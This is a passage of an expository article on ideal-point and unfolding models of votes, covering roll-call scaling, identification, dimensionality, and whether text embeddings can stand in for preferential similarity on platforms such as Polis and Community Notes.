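# Ideal-point models of votes and low-dimensional preference projections of text embeddings

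## Votes, ideal points and sentence embeddings

An ideal-point model is a mathematical model of voting that places voters and the things they vote on in one space. It assumes that each voter favours whatever lies near their own preferred position, the ideal point. The idea has its roots in Hotelling's law of 1929, about competition along a line, and in Duncan Black's median voter theorem of 1948. Anthony Downs developed it into an account of party competition in 1957. Political scientists have since used such models to place legislators by their recorded votes. More recent work applies the idea to text. A sentence encoder, a trained model that turns a text into a list of numbers, gives every sentence a position in a space, and researchers want to know whether they can tell from distances in that space who would agree with what.

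Online consultations create a practical need to estimate views that participants haven't expressed in votes. On Polis, an open-source platform used by public bodies in Taiwan, Finland and several other countries, participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, which they see one at a time. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found a median of 332 participants, a median of 128 statements and a median of 32.5 votes per participant. These are separate medians, so they don't describe one typical conversation. Many participants vote on every statement they can when the organiser keeps the list short, but many vote on only a small share when participants keep adding statements. In that case, the votes leave out most of what an organiser would like to know about those people's views.

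A participant who has written one statement may disagree with another that lies close to it in the encoder's space. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives an example. In the starting text, the writer holds that "It should be legal" and that religion has no place in politics if we want to be free. ("It" is undefined but probably refers to abortion, the topic of two surveys among the paper's eleven datasets.) A second text changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", and keeps every other word. A third expresses the original view in new words: "To ensure true freedom, it's crucial that legislation remains secular, without religious influence." On a scale with a maximum of 1, the encoder sentence-T5-XL gives the starting text a similarity of 0.87 to its reversal and 0.82 to the reworded version. Predicting agreement from these scores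 would wrongly suggest that the writer prefers the reversal to the reworded version.

### From a table of votes to an ideal point

Votes on a platform like Polis form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) allows each cell to be agree, disagree or missing. Gelauff explains the platform with a toy conversation about whether cats or dogs make better pets. Here are three of its statements, with invented votes from three hypothetical participants.

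| | Dogs are more loyal | Cats require less care | Rabbits are undervalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | disagree | |
| Ben | disagree | agree | agree |
| Chloe | agree | | |

Chloe voted with Ana on dogs, so she might also vote with Ana on cats. *On the Complexity of Opinions and Online Discussions* (2018) turns this kind of reasoning into a model. It gives every voter and every comment a position in one shared space and works out those positions from the recorded upvotes and downvotes, without anyone having to read the comments.

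The rabbit column is harder. Suppose Ben wrote that statement a minute ago and nobody else has voted on it. His "agree" is there only because Polis assumes that authors support their own statements. We can't tell from the votes how Ana's and Chloe's views on it would differ, so the only evidence left is the statement's wording. The same problem arises when a language model drafts a summary statement that no participant has seen.

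An ideal point turns "near" into arithmetic. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* describes the common assumption: a person prefers the alternatives that lie closer to their ideal point, as measured by ordinary straight-line distance. Take a debate on the minimum wage in which only the amount matters, and a participant whose ideal is $15 an hour. One usual choice for how much the participant likes a proposal, the proposal's utility, is the squared distance with a minus sign in front:

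U = −‖u − x‖²

where u is the ideal point and x the position of the proposal. A proposal of $14 has utility −1 and a proposal of $17 has utility −4, so the participant prefers $14. The same person likes $11 exactly as little as $19. That is the characteristic claim of the model: there is a best position, and a proposal can miss it on either side. If people also care how quickly the increase comes, the line becomes a plane, and the formula stays as it is.

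Real people are less consistent than this, so the models add randomness. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one item to another is a logistic function of the margin, 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), where the margin is the first item's score minus the second's. The margin between $14 and $17 is −1 − (−4) = 3, so the participant has about a 95% chance of picking $14. The margin between $14 and $16 is zero, so the participant is equally likely to pick either.

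### Sentences as positions

In the wage debate, the positions were dollar amounts, which already lie on a line. Sentences need an encoder to give them positions. The encoder maps a text x to its embedding ψ(x), a vector of d numbers, where d is typically in the hundreds or more. Two embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Blair and colleagues set up their encoders to produce vectors of length one. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so ranking texts by highest cosine gives the same order as ranking them by smallest distance.

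A made-up encoder that outputs only three numbers can reproduce the failure in the legal example. The first number represents the stance, and the other two represent the wording.

| Text | Embedding | Cosine with the first text | First number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 1 | 0.28 |
| Opposite stance, same wording | (−0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.84 | −0.28 |
| Same stance, new wording | (0.28, 0.77, 0.58) | 0.82 | 0.28 |

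The first two rows take opposite stances, but this hardly affects their cosine similarity because the wording makes up most of each vector. Blair and colleagues call the directions that carry stance and values on a topic the preference subspace, S, and the part of the embedding outside S the nuisance component. Cosine similarity weights the two equally, so the nuisance component decides the ranking in this toy example because it is larger.

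The last column of the table shows a small example of the remedy, a linear map from three dimensions to one that keeps the first number and drops the other two. In general, a linear map, written Lᵀ, turns d numbers into r numbers, each a weighted sum of the original d; here the weights are 1, 0 and 0. After the map, the reworded text has the same position as the starting text, and the reversed one is 0.56 away. The map determines which differences count and, by stretching distances, how strongly they count. With weights 1, 0 and 0, the squared distances differ by just 0.31, so the Bradley-Terry model gives only a 58% chance that the writer prefers the reworded text. With weights 3, 0 and 0, the chance rises to 94%.

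No real encoder has a coordinate reserved for stance. A stance direction, if one exists, combines many coordinates, and its weights can be estimated from votes on the topic. In the legal example, a projection that Blair and colleagues fitted to such votes lowered the similarity of the reversed text from 0.87 to −0.74 and raised that of the reworded text from 0.82 to 0.99.

Before we can fit or check anything of this kind, we must convert the votes into comparisons that a distance can get right or wrong. Blair and colleagues use triplets. Each consists of an anchor (a text the participant wrote), a statement the same participant rated higher, and a statement they rated lower. If Ben later agrees with "Rabbits are quiet", his table row yields two triplets. His comment on rabbits is the anchor, and each of his two agreements, on cats and on quiet rabbits, is paired with his one disagreement,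 on dogs. This leaves out his automatic vote for his own comment. Someone who agrees with 20 statements and disagrees with 20 yields 400 triplets per anchor. If a survey asks for ratings on a scale, every pair of statements that a participant rated differently forms a triplet with the anchor. A scorer is a formula that calculates how much a person should like a statement. It orders a triplet correctly if it gives the higher-rated statement the higher score.

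This form has limitations. Two statements that Ben agrees with make no triplet, although he may like one far more than the other. People who vote but never write have no anchor, and therefore no position. Blair and colleagues kept only participants in the Polis data who had written at least one comment and voted on at least five others. And because each triplet compares two statements for one person, a scorer can order every pair correctly without indicating how near a statement must be for that person to agree with it.

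### Semantic and preferential similarity

The figure of 0.87 is a reasonable measure of semantic similarity, by which two texts are close when they treat the same matter in similar terms. Developers mostly train and evaluate encoders on tasks such as search and the recognition of similar texts. For those tasks, a statement and its reversal belong together, since a person searching for material on religion and abortion law would want both. Collective decisions need preferential similarity, which Blair and colleagues define by what people endorse. The nearer a text is to a participant, the more the participant should agree with it.

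Two texts can be close under one definition and far apart under the other. Changing one word can reverse a statement's stance while leaving its topic and nearly all its vocabulary the same. Conversely, two statements can share no vocabulary, or even address different questions, and still appeal to the same people. The reworded text in the legal example is an imperfect case of this, because it says that legislation should be secular but doesn't say that anything should be legal. A person could want secular laws and oppose abortion on non-religious grounds, and for that person the two texts would not be preferentially close. Calling them a match is a judgement about the people who hold these views, probably a good one, which votes can establish but the sentences alone can't.

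The problem is easy to miss because people who share a stance often share phrases, so a distance that mostly reflects wording will still predict many votes. Blair and colleagues treat this as confounding. On natural data, a good prediction might come from the preference subspace, from the nuisance component, or from both varying together. To tell these apart, they construct hard triplets like the legal example, in which the text that is more similar in wording is less similar in stance.

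### Distance as a stand-in for agreement

Several methods for collective decisions already assume that the same people will approve of texts that are close together. Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Probably Approximately Consensus*, look for common ground as a region of opinion space. They assume that embedding and dimension reduction have arranged statements along one line. In their AI policy example, the line runs from unhindered development to a permanent ban on systems beyond some threshold. Each voter approves of one interval on the line, and the method searches for the interval with the most net approval, giving more weight to positions that many statements occupy. The method therefore depends on the order of the statements. If a call for regulation and its word-for-word denial end up side by side, a voter who approves of one and rejects the other must have an interval that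 ends between them. The method can then pick an interval that includes both, treating two contradictory statements as common ground.

Embeddings are also used to audit representation. In a deliberative poll, hundreds of citizens may propose questions for a panel of experts who have time for only a few. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, test whether the chosen questions satisfy justified representation, a fairness condition from voting theory. If 200 people may ask ten questions, then roughly any 20 of them with shared preferences should have at least one question that represents them. Checking this requires a number for how much each participant values each question, including questions written by a language model. De and colleagues use the cosine similarity between that question and the participant's own. They keep the measure this simple because organisers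 know very little about each participant and moderators must be able to explain the result. They validated it on pairs of questions that people had labelled as having the same or different meanings. This supports it as a measure of semantic similarity but doesn't show whether participants would feel represented by a similar question. That may matter less for questions than for opinions, since an expert's answer to a hostile version of my question may still tell me what I wanted to know. Still, an audit could count a group as represented by a question that presupposes the opposite of what its members believe. De and colleagues have built their audit into a platform that has hosted hundreds of deliberations in more than 50 countries.

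Polis forms its opinion groups from votes, so similar phrasing can't distort them, though the vote table still has gaps. An organiser who wants to group people before they vote could cluster the embeddings of what they wrote, then seat them so that each discussion contains some disagreement. Blair and colleagues propose this as a use for an embedding that tracks preferences. If the embedding tracks wording instead, a group that looks balanced might consist of people who agree but write differently. The same error would affect the choice of a few statements to represent everyone. Methods for making that choice borrow from the problem of where to put fire stations or shops, and try to keep the average participant, or the worst-placed one, close to a chosen statement. But a nearby statement represents a participant poorly if it is the opposite of their own.

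Missing opinions can also be filled in by a language model instead of from distances between embeddings. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) has a language model predict how participants would rate statements they have not rated. An advantage of embedding distances is that once people and texts have positions, existing methods for clustering and for choosing locations apply directly, with no new prediction for each pair of person and statement.

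The harm from a bad distance measure depends on how people use the result. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that computed pictures of a group's opinion can help its members discover common ground but should not be used to make binding decisions. An organiser who treats a cluster as a suggestion can read its statements and notice that half of them contradict the other half, but if the clusters feed straight into a decision, the statements might go unread.

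## How a model fitted to votes alone produces a latent space

In the minimum-wage example, every proposal came with a dollar amount, so only the participants' ideal points were unknown. With only a table of votes, an analyst has to simultaneously estimate positions for the voters and the proposals. These positions make up a latent space, so called because nobody observes its coordinates directly.

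The estimates depend on an assumption about what a vote expresses. Legislators choose between the outcome if a bill passes and the outcome if it fails. Polis participants react to a single statement, and they may agree simply because it is close enough to their own view. The two assumptions lead to different formulas and different predictions about people at the extremes.

### Choosing between two outcomes

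Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, start from a roll call, a vote in which the legislature records each member's choice. It offers a yea outcome at position p and a nay outcome at position q. A legislator with ideal point u gets utility −‖u − p‖² from the yea outcome and −‖u − q‖² from the nay outcome, plus a random error in each case, and votes for whichever comes out higher. Leaving the errors aside, the difference is

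‖u − q‖² − ‖u − p‖² = 2(p − q)·u + ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

Both squares on the left contain ‖u‖², so the subtraction removes it, and what remains is linear in u. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, this difference is also the log-odds of a yea, the logarithm of the probability of a yea divided by the probability of a nay:

log-odds = β·u − α, where β = 2(p − q) and α = ‖p‖² − ‖q‖²

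Clinton and colleagues mainly use normal errors, which give a very similar curve.

Suppose the minimum wage is $13 and a bill would raise it to $14. Then β is 2, α is 196 − 169 = 27, and the log-odds of a yea vote are 2u − 27. They are zero for a legislator whose ideal is $13.50, halfway between the two outcomes. The probability of a yea vote keeps rising with the legislator's ideal, even above $14. It is 95% at an ideal of $15. A legislator whose ideal is $18 is almost certain to vote yea because $14, though far too low for them, is closer to their ideal than $13.

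Educational testers already used this formula, which they call the two-parameter item-response model. For them, u is a student's ability, α is related to the difficulty of a question, and β measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. In *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, Gerrish and Blei (2012) call the slope a bill's polarity and the constant, with its sign reversed, its popularity. A bill with high popularity and almost no polarity passes nearly unanimously, and we learn very little from it about anyone's position.

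The formula no longer contains p and q separately, and an analyst usually can't recover them from the votes. A bill that would raise the wage from $12 to $15 has the same midpoint as the one above. If the random errors on that roll call are three times as large, β is again 2 and α is again 27, so every legislator has the same probability of voting yea on either bill. As Jackman (2001) explains in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, an analyst can recover the set of points equally far from both outcomes. This set is called a cut point when the space is a line and a cutting line when it is a plane.

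The same cancellation occurs in the triplets of Blair and colleagues. When a participant compares two statements, ‖u‖² drops out of the margin, leaving one term that depends on the participant and one that depends only on the statements.

### Agreeing with a single statement

A Polis participant who reads "The minimum wage should be $14" has no second outcome to compare it with. A natural model is that people agree when the statement is near enough:

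log-odds of agreeing = τ − ‖u − x‖²

Here x is the position of the statement, and τ is the squared distance between the statement and a person's ideal point at which the person is equally likely to agree or disagree. Psychologists call this kind of model unfolding, after work by Clyde Coombs and others in the 1950s and 1960s. If a line of statements is folded at a person's ideal point, reading outwards from the fold gives that person's order of preference. The analyst unfolds many such orders to recover the original line.

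If a statement is at 0, τ is 1, and three people are at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, their log-odds of agreeing are −1.25, 1 and −1.25, which give probabilities of about 0.22, 0.73 and 0.22. No linear model on the same line can reproduce this, because its log-odds at 0 are always the average of its log-odds at −1.5 and 1.5. If both outer people have log-odds of −1.25, the person in the middle must too. The model's best fit gives all three a probability of 0.39. Moving the three people to other points on the line doesn't help as long as the middle one stays between the other two.

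A linear model can do it with a second dimension. Expanding the square gives

τ − ‖u − x‖² = 2x·u − ‖u‖² + τ − ‖x‖²

and this time nothing cancels ‖u‖². But if each person on the line gets the two coordinates u and u², the expression is linear in those two coordinates. The people then lie along a parabola, and a straight cutting line can separate the middle from both ends. So a linear model may need two dimensions for opinions that vary along only one. Anyone who finds a second dimension in a linear fit should check whether the people form a curve before looking for a second political issue.

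The exact form of the curve can vary. With τ = 1, even a person whose ideal point coincides with the statement disagrees 27% of the time. *Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization* (Chen, Ying and Zhang, 2020) gives an example of a curve on which agreement is certain at distance zero and becomes less likely as distance grows. Its general model allows any fixed function that decreases with distance. An analyst can also give each statement its own τ, since people far from some statements still agree with them.

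Legislators sometimes vote in this pattern too. Lei and Rodriguez (2024), in *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data*, give each roll call one yea position with a nay position on either side of it. One nay position might be the status quo, and the other a more extreme policy that some members would rather hold out for. The probability of a yea is then

e^(−(u − p)²) / (e^(−(u − p)²) + e^(−(u − q₁)²) + e^(−(u − q₂)²))

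where q₁ and q₂ are the two nay positions. If q₂ moves off towards infinity, its term vanishes and the linear model returns.

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023), fits a close relative of this model to the US House of 2019–2020. On one procedural vote, all 230 Democrats present voted yea and all 197 Republicans voted nay, and the fitted curve only rises or only falls across the political spectrum. On the first vote on the chamber's rules, the curve is high for most Democrats and the more centrist Republicans, and lower for the more extreme members of both parties. A linear model can explain a far-left member's nay on such a vote only by shifting that member to the right, and after enough similar votes the member looks like a centrist.

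### NOMINATE and the shape of utility

NOMINATE, which Poole and Rosenthal introduced in 1985, is the best-known method for placing members of the US Congress. Like the model of Clinton and colleagues, it compares a yea outcome with a nay outcome, but the utility function is a bell curve:

U = b·exp(−w²‖u − x‖²/2)

where b sets the height of the bell relative to the random errors and w sets how quickly it falls. Near the ideal point, a bell and an upside-down parabola look much alike. Far away, the parabola keeps getting steeper while the bell flattens out towards zero. A legislator who is a long way from both outcomes therefore gets almost nothing from either one and is close to indifferent.

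The next table compares the four models on the $14 proposal. The models in the two middle columns of the comparison with $13 differ only in utility. I set b to 5 and w to 1 for the bell, and I put the second nay position at $18 for the last column.

| Ideal wage | Near enough to $14 (τ = 1) | Linear: $14 against $13 | Bell-shaped: $14 against $13 | $14 against $13 or $18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 5% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
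| $13 | 50% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| $14 | 73% | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| $15 | 50% | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| $18 | under 1% | over 99% | 50% | under 1% |

The models' predictions are nearly the same for the person at $12 but completely different for the person at $18. With bell-shaped utility, the probability of a yes vote falls back towards 50% but never below it on that side of the cut point, because $14 is still the nearer of the two outcomes. Only the models in the outer columns predict that the person at $18 will vote no.

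Variants include a version of NOMINATE whose utility function mixes the bell and the parabola, and optimal classification, which looks for the cutting planes that classify the most votes correctly (Carroll 2023, *Ideal Point Estimation*). The assumed shape of the utility function matters because, if legislators may have any strictly concave utility functions and the yea and nay positions are free, any set of ideal points is compatible with every recorded vote, even in one dimension. The votes therefore yield informative positions only when combined with assumptions such as symmetry.

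### Fitting the positions

Given a guess at all the positions, each of these models assigns a probability to every vote. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over the votes that people actually cast. Analysts usually work with its logarithm:

log L = Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

where P is the model's probability of agreement, y is 1 for agree and 0 for disagree, and the sum runs over the filled cells only. In the earlier table about pets, six of the nine cells have a vote, so the sum has six terms. Chloe's missing votes on cats and rabbits don't count as disagreement or as half an agreement. They simply don't appear.

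This treatment is safe if the reason a vote is missing has nothing to do with how the person would have voted. Chen and colleagues study the simple case in which every cell has the same chance of being empty. In real data, the reason may be related to the vote. A legislator might skip an embarrassing vote, and a participant might leave a consultation after reading several hostile statements. Carroll lists an estimator by Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl that models non-response along with the vote.

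Chloe has voted only once, which creates another difficulty. Suppose that in a linear model the log-odds of agreeing that dogs are more loyal are 2u. Chloe's "agree" becomes more probable the further right she is placed, so maximizing the likelihood alone would put her at infinity. A prior, which is a distribution describing plausible positions before any votes come in, prevents this. With a standard normal prior, the analyst subtracts u²/2 from the log-likelihood, and her best position is about 0.52. If she agreed with a second statement with the same slope and cut point, it would rise to about 0.74. This subtraction is also called a penalty on large coordinates. Chen and colleagues instead use a hard limit, keeping every position within a fixed distance of the origin.

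Priors make it possible to estimate a member's position from a short voting record. Clinton and colleagues compare their method with W-NOMINATE, a version of NOMINATE for a single period, on the US House of 1999–2000. W-NOMINATE discarded lopsided votes, which left 871 roll calls, and gave no position to Bob Livingston, who resigned after voting on 19 of them. Clinton and colleagues used all 1,073 roll calls that were not unanimous and placed every member, including Livingston. Their method also estimates the uncertainty that comes from basing a position on so few votes.

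All the positions are unknown at once, but if someone supplied the bills' parameters, finding each legislator's ideal point would be an ordinary regression on that legislator's votes. Likewise, with the ideal points in hand, each bill's slope and constant would come from a regression on the votes for that bill. Most fitting methods go back and forth between these two problems. Clinton and colleagues do so by random simulation, repeating three steps:

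1. For each legislator and bill, draw a value for the difference in utility between yea and nay. It must be positive if the legislator voted yea and negative if nay. If the vote is missing, it can be either.
2. Treating those values and the current ideal points as known, draw new slopes and constants for the bills.
3. Treating the bills as known, draw new ideal points.

After many rounds, the draws follow the posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the evidence from the votes. Their average gives an estimate, and their spread measures its uncertainty. For one US Senate with 102 ideal points, 596 roll calls and 58,156 recorded votes, half a million rounds took just over three hours on a desktop computer of the time.

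Chen and colleagues fit the distance model by gradient ascent. The algorithm moves each person's position a small step in the direction that raises the likelihood of that person's votes, and moves any position that crosses the outer limit back to it. It then does the same for each statement, using the votes on that statement, and repeats both steps until the positions settle. The algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so in their simulations they ran it from ten random starting points and kept the result with the highest likelihood.

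With n voters, m roll calls and d dimensions, the linear model has nd + m(d + 1) parameters. For a Senate with 100 members and 534 roll calls, that makes 1,168 in one dimension and 1,802 in two. Every new voter or roll call adds more, so the usual theory of maximum likelihood, which assumes a fixed number of parameters and a growing number of observations, doesn't apply directly.

Chen and colleagues prove that the distance model nevertheless recovers the true arrangement as the numbers of people and statements both grow, provided that both are well spread through the space. For incomplete tables, their result requires more than (N + J)·log(NJ) votes for N people and J statements. With 332 people and 128 statements, that is about 4,900 of the 42,496 cells. The theorem describes very large tables, so this number of votes does not guarantee recovery in a consultation of this size, but it indicates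 that most of the table can be empty. In their simulations with full tables, the average error fell from 0.016 with 200 statements to 0.0032 with 1,000, while the number of people grew in proportion.

An analyst must also choose the number of dimensions. Adding one can't worsen the model's best fit to the votes it was fitted to, so that fit is a poor guide. A better test is to hide perhaps a tenth of the recorded votes, fit the model with one, two and then three dimensions, and compare the probabilities each version assigns to the hidden votes. When an extra dimension no longer improves those probabilities, it is probably fitting noise. The hidden votes should come from people and statements that still have other votes in the table; otherwise the test measures something different. Jackman instead checks whether many bills have slopes near zero in one dimension, in which case another dimension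 may be worth trying.

### What the votes leave undetermined

The probabilities in a distance model depend only on how far people are from statements. Moving every person and statement ten units to the right changes none of those distances, and neither does rotating or reflecting the whole arrangement, so the votes can't determine which of these arrangements is correct. In the formula τ − ‖u − x‖², the coefficient on squared distance is 1, which fixes the unit of length relative to the randomness in people's votes. If the analyst also estimates that coefficient, scale becomes arbitrary too, because doubling every coordinate and dividing the coefficient by four leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

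Sometimes the distances between people and statements don't determine the arrangement, even up to these changes. Chen and colleagues give an example with three people and two statements. The first person is 1 unit from statement A and 3 from statement B, the second is 2 from each, and the third is 3 from A and 1 from B. They could all lie on one line, with the statements at 0 and 4 and the people at 1, 2 and 3. But the statements could also be at 0 and 2, with the first and third people on the line at −1 and 3 and the second person off the line. The first and third people are 2 units apart in the first arrangement and 4 in the second. A larger and more varied set of people and statements normally removes this ambiguity.

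Votes determine the ideal points far less fully in a linear model. The vote probabilities depend on the product β·u, so an analyst can apply any invertible linear change to the ideal points and undo it in the slopes. Such a change can stretch one axis or slant the axes towards each other, which can alter who is close to whom. If Ana is at (0, 0), Ben at (1, 0) and Chloe at (0, 2), Ana's nearest neighbour is Ben. Tripling everyone's first coordinate and dividing every bill's first slope by three leaves every probability the same, but Ana's nearest neighbour is now Chloe. Clusters based on distance in such a space therefore depend partly on which of these equivalent sets of coordinates the analyst chose before clustering.

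To settle the choice, the analyst must add restrictions. In d dimensions, an invertible linear change has d² free parameters and a shift has d more, so Clinton and colleagues require d(d + 1) restrictions. On a line, two are enough, and they suggest fixing Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, at −1 and Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, at +1. Everyone else's position is then measured relative to those two senators. In two dimensions, the analyst has to fix three legislators who do not lie on one line.

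Another option is to require that the ideal points have a mean of zero and a variance of one. On a line, this leaves only the choice of which end is left and which is right. In a plane, the analyst can also require that the two coordinates be uncorrelated, but rotations remain. Jackman counts eight equivalent solutions in two dimensions under standard normal priors, since each axis can be reversed and the two can change places. That count seems too low, because a standard normal prior in the plane has the same density after any rotation. Unless the priors on the bills favour particular axes, solutions at all the angles in between fit equally well. Jackman's preferred remedy, which works in either case, uses a few bills as reference points, for example by requiring that one bill have a positive slope on the first dimension and a slope of zero on the second. This also gives the first dimension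 a recognisable subject.

Such restrictions make the coordinates reproducible, but they don't add evidence about distances. Setting both variances to one makes the two dimensions equally wide by convention, even if one concerns a question that hardly anyone cares about.

### Statements nobody has voted on

When someone adds a new statement, its column in the table is empty, so the likelihood doesn't depend on its position. A prior gives it a distribution over positions, but the same one for every new statement. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (Vafa, Naidu and Blei, 2020) describes the common choice of standard normal priors for ideal points, polarity and popularity. Under these priors, a new bill's polarity is as likely to be positive as negative, so averaging over the possibilities gives every legislator a 50% chance of voting yea. In a distance model with a prior centred on the origin, the model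 predicts that people near the middle are more likely to agree, but it makes the same prediction for "Rabbits are undervalued" and "Rabbits are overrated".

Ben's automatic agreement with the rabbit statement pulls its position slightly towards Ben's, and a few more votes from people at different positions in the space would locate it roughly. More votes on the older statements don't help locate the new one, because they improve the estimates of people's positions but add no votes to its column.

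The same limitation applies to people. The candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination had no shared voting record, so Vafa and colleagues estimated their positions from their tweets. For bills without votes, Gerrish and Blei built a model in 2011 that predicts a bill's polarity and popularity from its text. Blair and colleagues use text for both participants and statements. They compute a participant's ideal point from the anchor and a statement's position from its wording, so a new statement has a position as soon as someone writes it.

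## What legislatures and online platforms show about such spaces

Researchers have fitted spaces to the votes of the US Congress for about forty years, and most have concluded that a single line is nearly enough. This could mean either that one line predicts how legislators vote or that their preferences vary along one line, and the evidence for the first claim is much better.

### How many dimensions Congress needs

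To judge how much each extra dimension helps, analysts often use the aggregate proportional reduction in error, or APRE. It compares the model's mistakes with those of someone who always guesses that a legislator votes with the majority:

APRE = Σ (minority votes − model's errors) / Σ minority votes

Both sums run over the roll calls. If a bill passes by 60 to 40, guessing "yea" for everyone is wrong 40 times. A model that is wrong 8 times scores (40 − 8)/40 = 0.8. *Polarization and Ideology* (Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, 2014) shows that one or two dimensions account for most votes in the US Senate of 1945–2010, and that the second dimension adds almost nothing in recent Congresses.

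These scores measure fit to the same votes used to fit the model. Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, instead used the test on hidden votes described earlier, holding out a random tenth. For the Senate of 2005–2007, with 102 senators and 645 roll calls, a one-dimensional model predicted nearly 90% of the hidden votes, about 20 percentage points more than a model based only on each bill's popularity. None of the models with more dimensions, up to 25, did significantly better.

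They ran the same test on the public. For 2,054 respondents to a 2012 election survey with 28 policy questions, one dimension predicted 69% of the hidden answers, against 62% without ideal points. In another survey, people said how they would vote on ten bills that had come before Congress, and the figures were 71% and 63%. More dimensions didn't help in either case. Similar models of film ratings keep improving until they have 30 or 60 dimensions, so the method can detect many dimensions when they exist.

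Marble and Tyler explain this by distinguishing dimensionality, the number of lines of disagreement that people share, from constraint, how far those lines determine what any one person thinks. A fiscal conservative might support generous unemployment benefits because they were once unemployed, and adding a dimension to the shared space doesn't help predict an opinion like that. Participants in a consultation probably resemble the survey respondents more than they resemble senators, so even a well-fitted space may leave many of their votes unexplained.

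It is harder to establish whether senators' preferences are one-dimensional, because a wide gap between two parties can hide other differences. For example, legislators might support a bill whenever their positions on two unrelated issues, taxes and fishing, add up to more than zero. If the positions are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a legislator's position on taxes predicts the vote 75% of the time. If the parties then move apart on taxes only, to averages of −2 and +2, party alone predicts 92% of the votes, although legislators care about fishing as much as before.

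Aldrich and colleagues simulated this on a larger scale. They drew ideal points for 101 legislators in spaces with 1 to 20 dimensions, moved two parties apart on at most four of those dimensions, and had the legislators vote on random proposals. They ran 3,600 simulations and fitted W-NOMINATE to 525 roll calls from each. When the parties didn't differ, one dimension fitted as well as it does in the real Senate only if the true space had three or fewer dimensions. When the party averages were three standard deviations apart, one dimension fitted even 15-dimensional simulated Senates as well as it fits real ones. The Senate of 1959–1960, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War, already had a gap of about that size.

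Fitting the model to each party separately removes the gap between the parties from the data. In the simulations, the scores then barely depended on polarisation, and they indicated few dimensions only when there were few. In the real Senate, one dimension has come to fit the whole chamber much better since the 1960s, but it doesn't fit either party better than it used to. We would expect this if the parties had moved apart while the number of issues that matter stayed much the same. A weakness of the comparison is that analysts have to drop every vote on which a party was united, so each party's scores come from a smaller and unusual set of roll calls.

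Marble and Tyler's held-out test doesn't fully answer this objection. It selects the number of dimensions that predicts best, and if party already explains most votes, a real second dimension may improve too few predictions to stand out. But the test recovered the true number of dimensions in their simulations with tables of similar size, so a dimension that affected many votes would probably have shown up. The number of dimensions also depends on which votes the analyst pools. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* reports that several dimensions are needed to explain votes on most major bills and policy areas, even though one seems to be enough for votes pooled over a whole Congress.

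### The opinion map on Polis

Polis fits a space during the consultation itself and shows it to participants as a map. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes three steps:

1. Fill each empty cell of the vote table with the average vote on that statement.
2. Reduce the completed table to two dimensions by principal component analysis. This treats each participant's row as a point and finds the plane that minimises the total squared distance between the points and their projections onto it.
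3. Divide the participants into a fixed number of clusters, so as to minimise the total squared distance between participants and the centre of their own cluster.

We can apply the first two steps to the earlier table of votes about pets, with agree as 1 and disagree as 0. Chloe didn't vote on cats, where Ana disagreed and Ben agreed, so she gets 0.5. Ana and Chloe both get 1 on rabbits, because the only vote there is Ben's agreement with his own statement. The rabbit column is then 1 for everybody and has no effect on the map. On the first principal component, Ana is at 0.58, Chloe at 0.25 and Ben at −0.83. Chloe has never disagreed with Ana, and is nearer the middle only because the first step filled in her missing vote on cats with 0.5, as if she had a moderate opinion. The models in the previous section skip empty cells.

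Grossi objects that principal component analysis was not designed for binary votes. It describes votes with straight lines, which can extend past the ends of the scale. In the pet example, Ben's position on the first component corresponds to a vote of 1.04 on cats, although full agreement is 1. A logistic model can't produce such a value. This may not matter much for a map that people use to orient themselves. Two problems that the method shares with other linear models are a bigger concern. First, opinions that vary along one line can form a curve across both dimensions of the map. Second, Aldrich and colleagues reproduced several of their findings about polarisation when they used principal component analysis in place of W-NOMINATE, so a bitter split over one question could also hide other disagreements on a Polis map.

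Grossi's other objections are about fairness. Filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. More accurate predictions don't remove that objection, and it also applies to Remesh, another consultation platform, which infers missing attitudes with more sophisticated algorithms. The clustering step minimises a total over all participants, so it can place a few people in a cluster whose centre is far from their views if this fits the majority better.

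### One dimension or two on Community Notes

On the social network X, the position of a text in a fitted space helps to decide whether the public sees it. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's system, Community Notes, aims to publish a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the basic model:

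predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is a constant, i_u describes how generous the rater is, and i_n describes how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. This is the linear model of roll calls with a rating in place of the log-odds and an added term for the rater's generosity.

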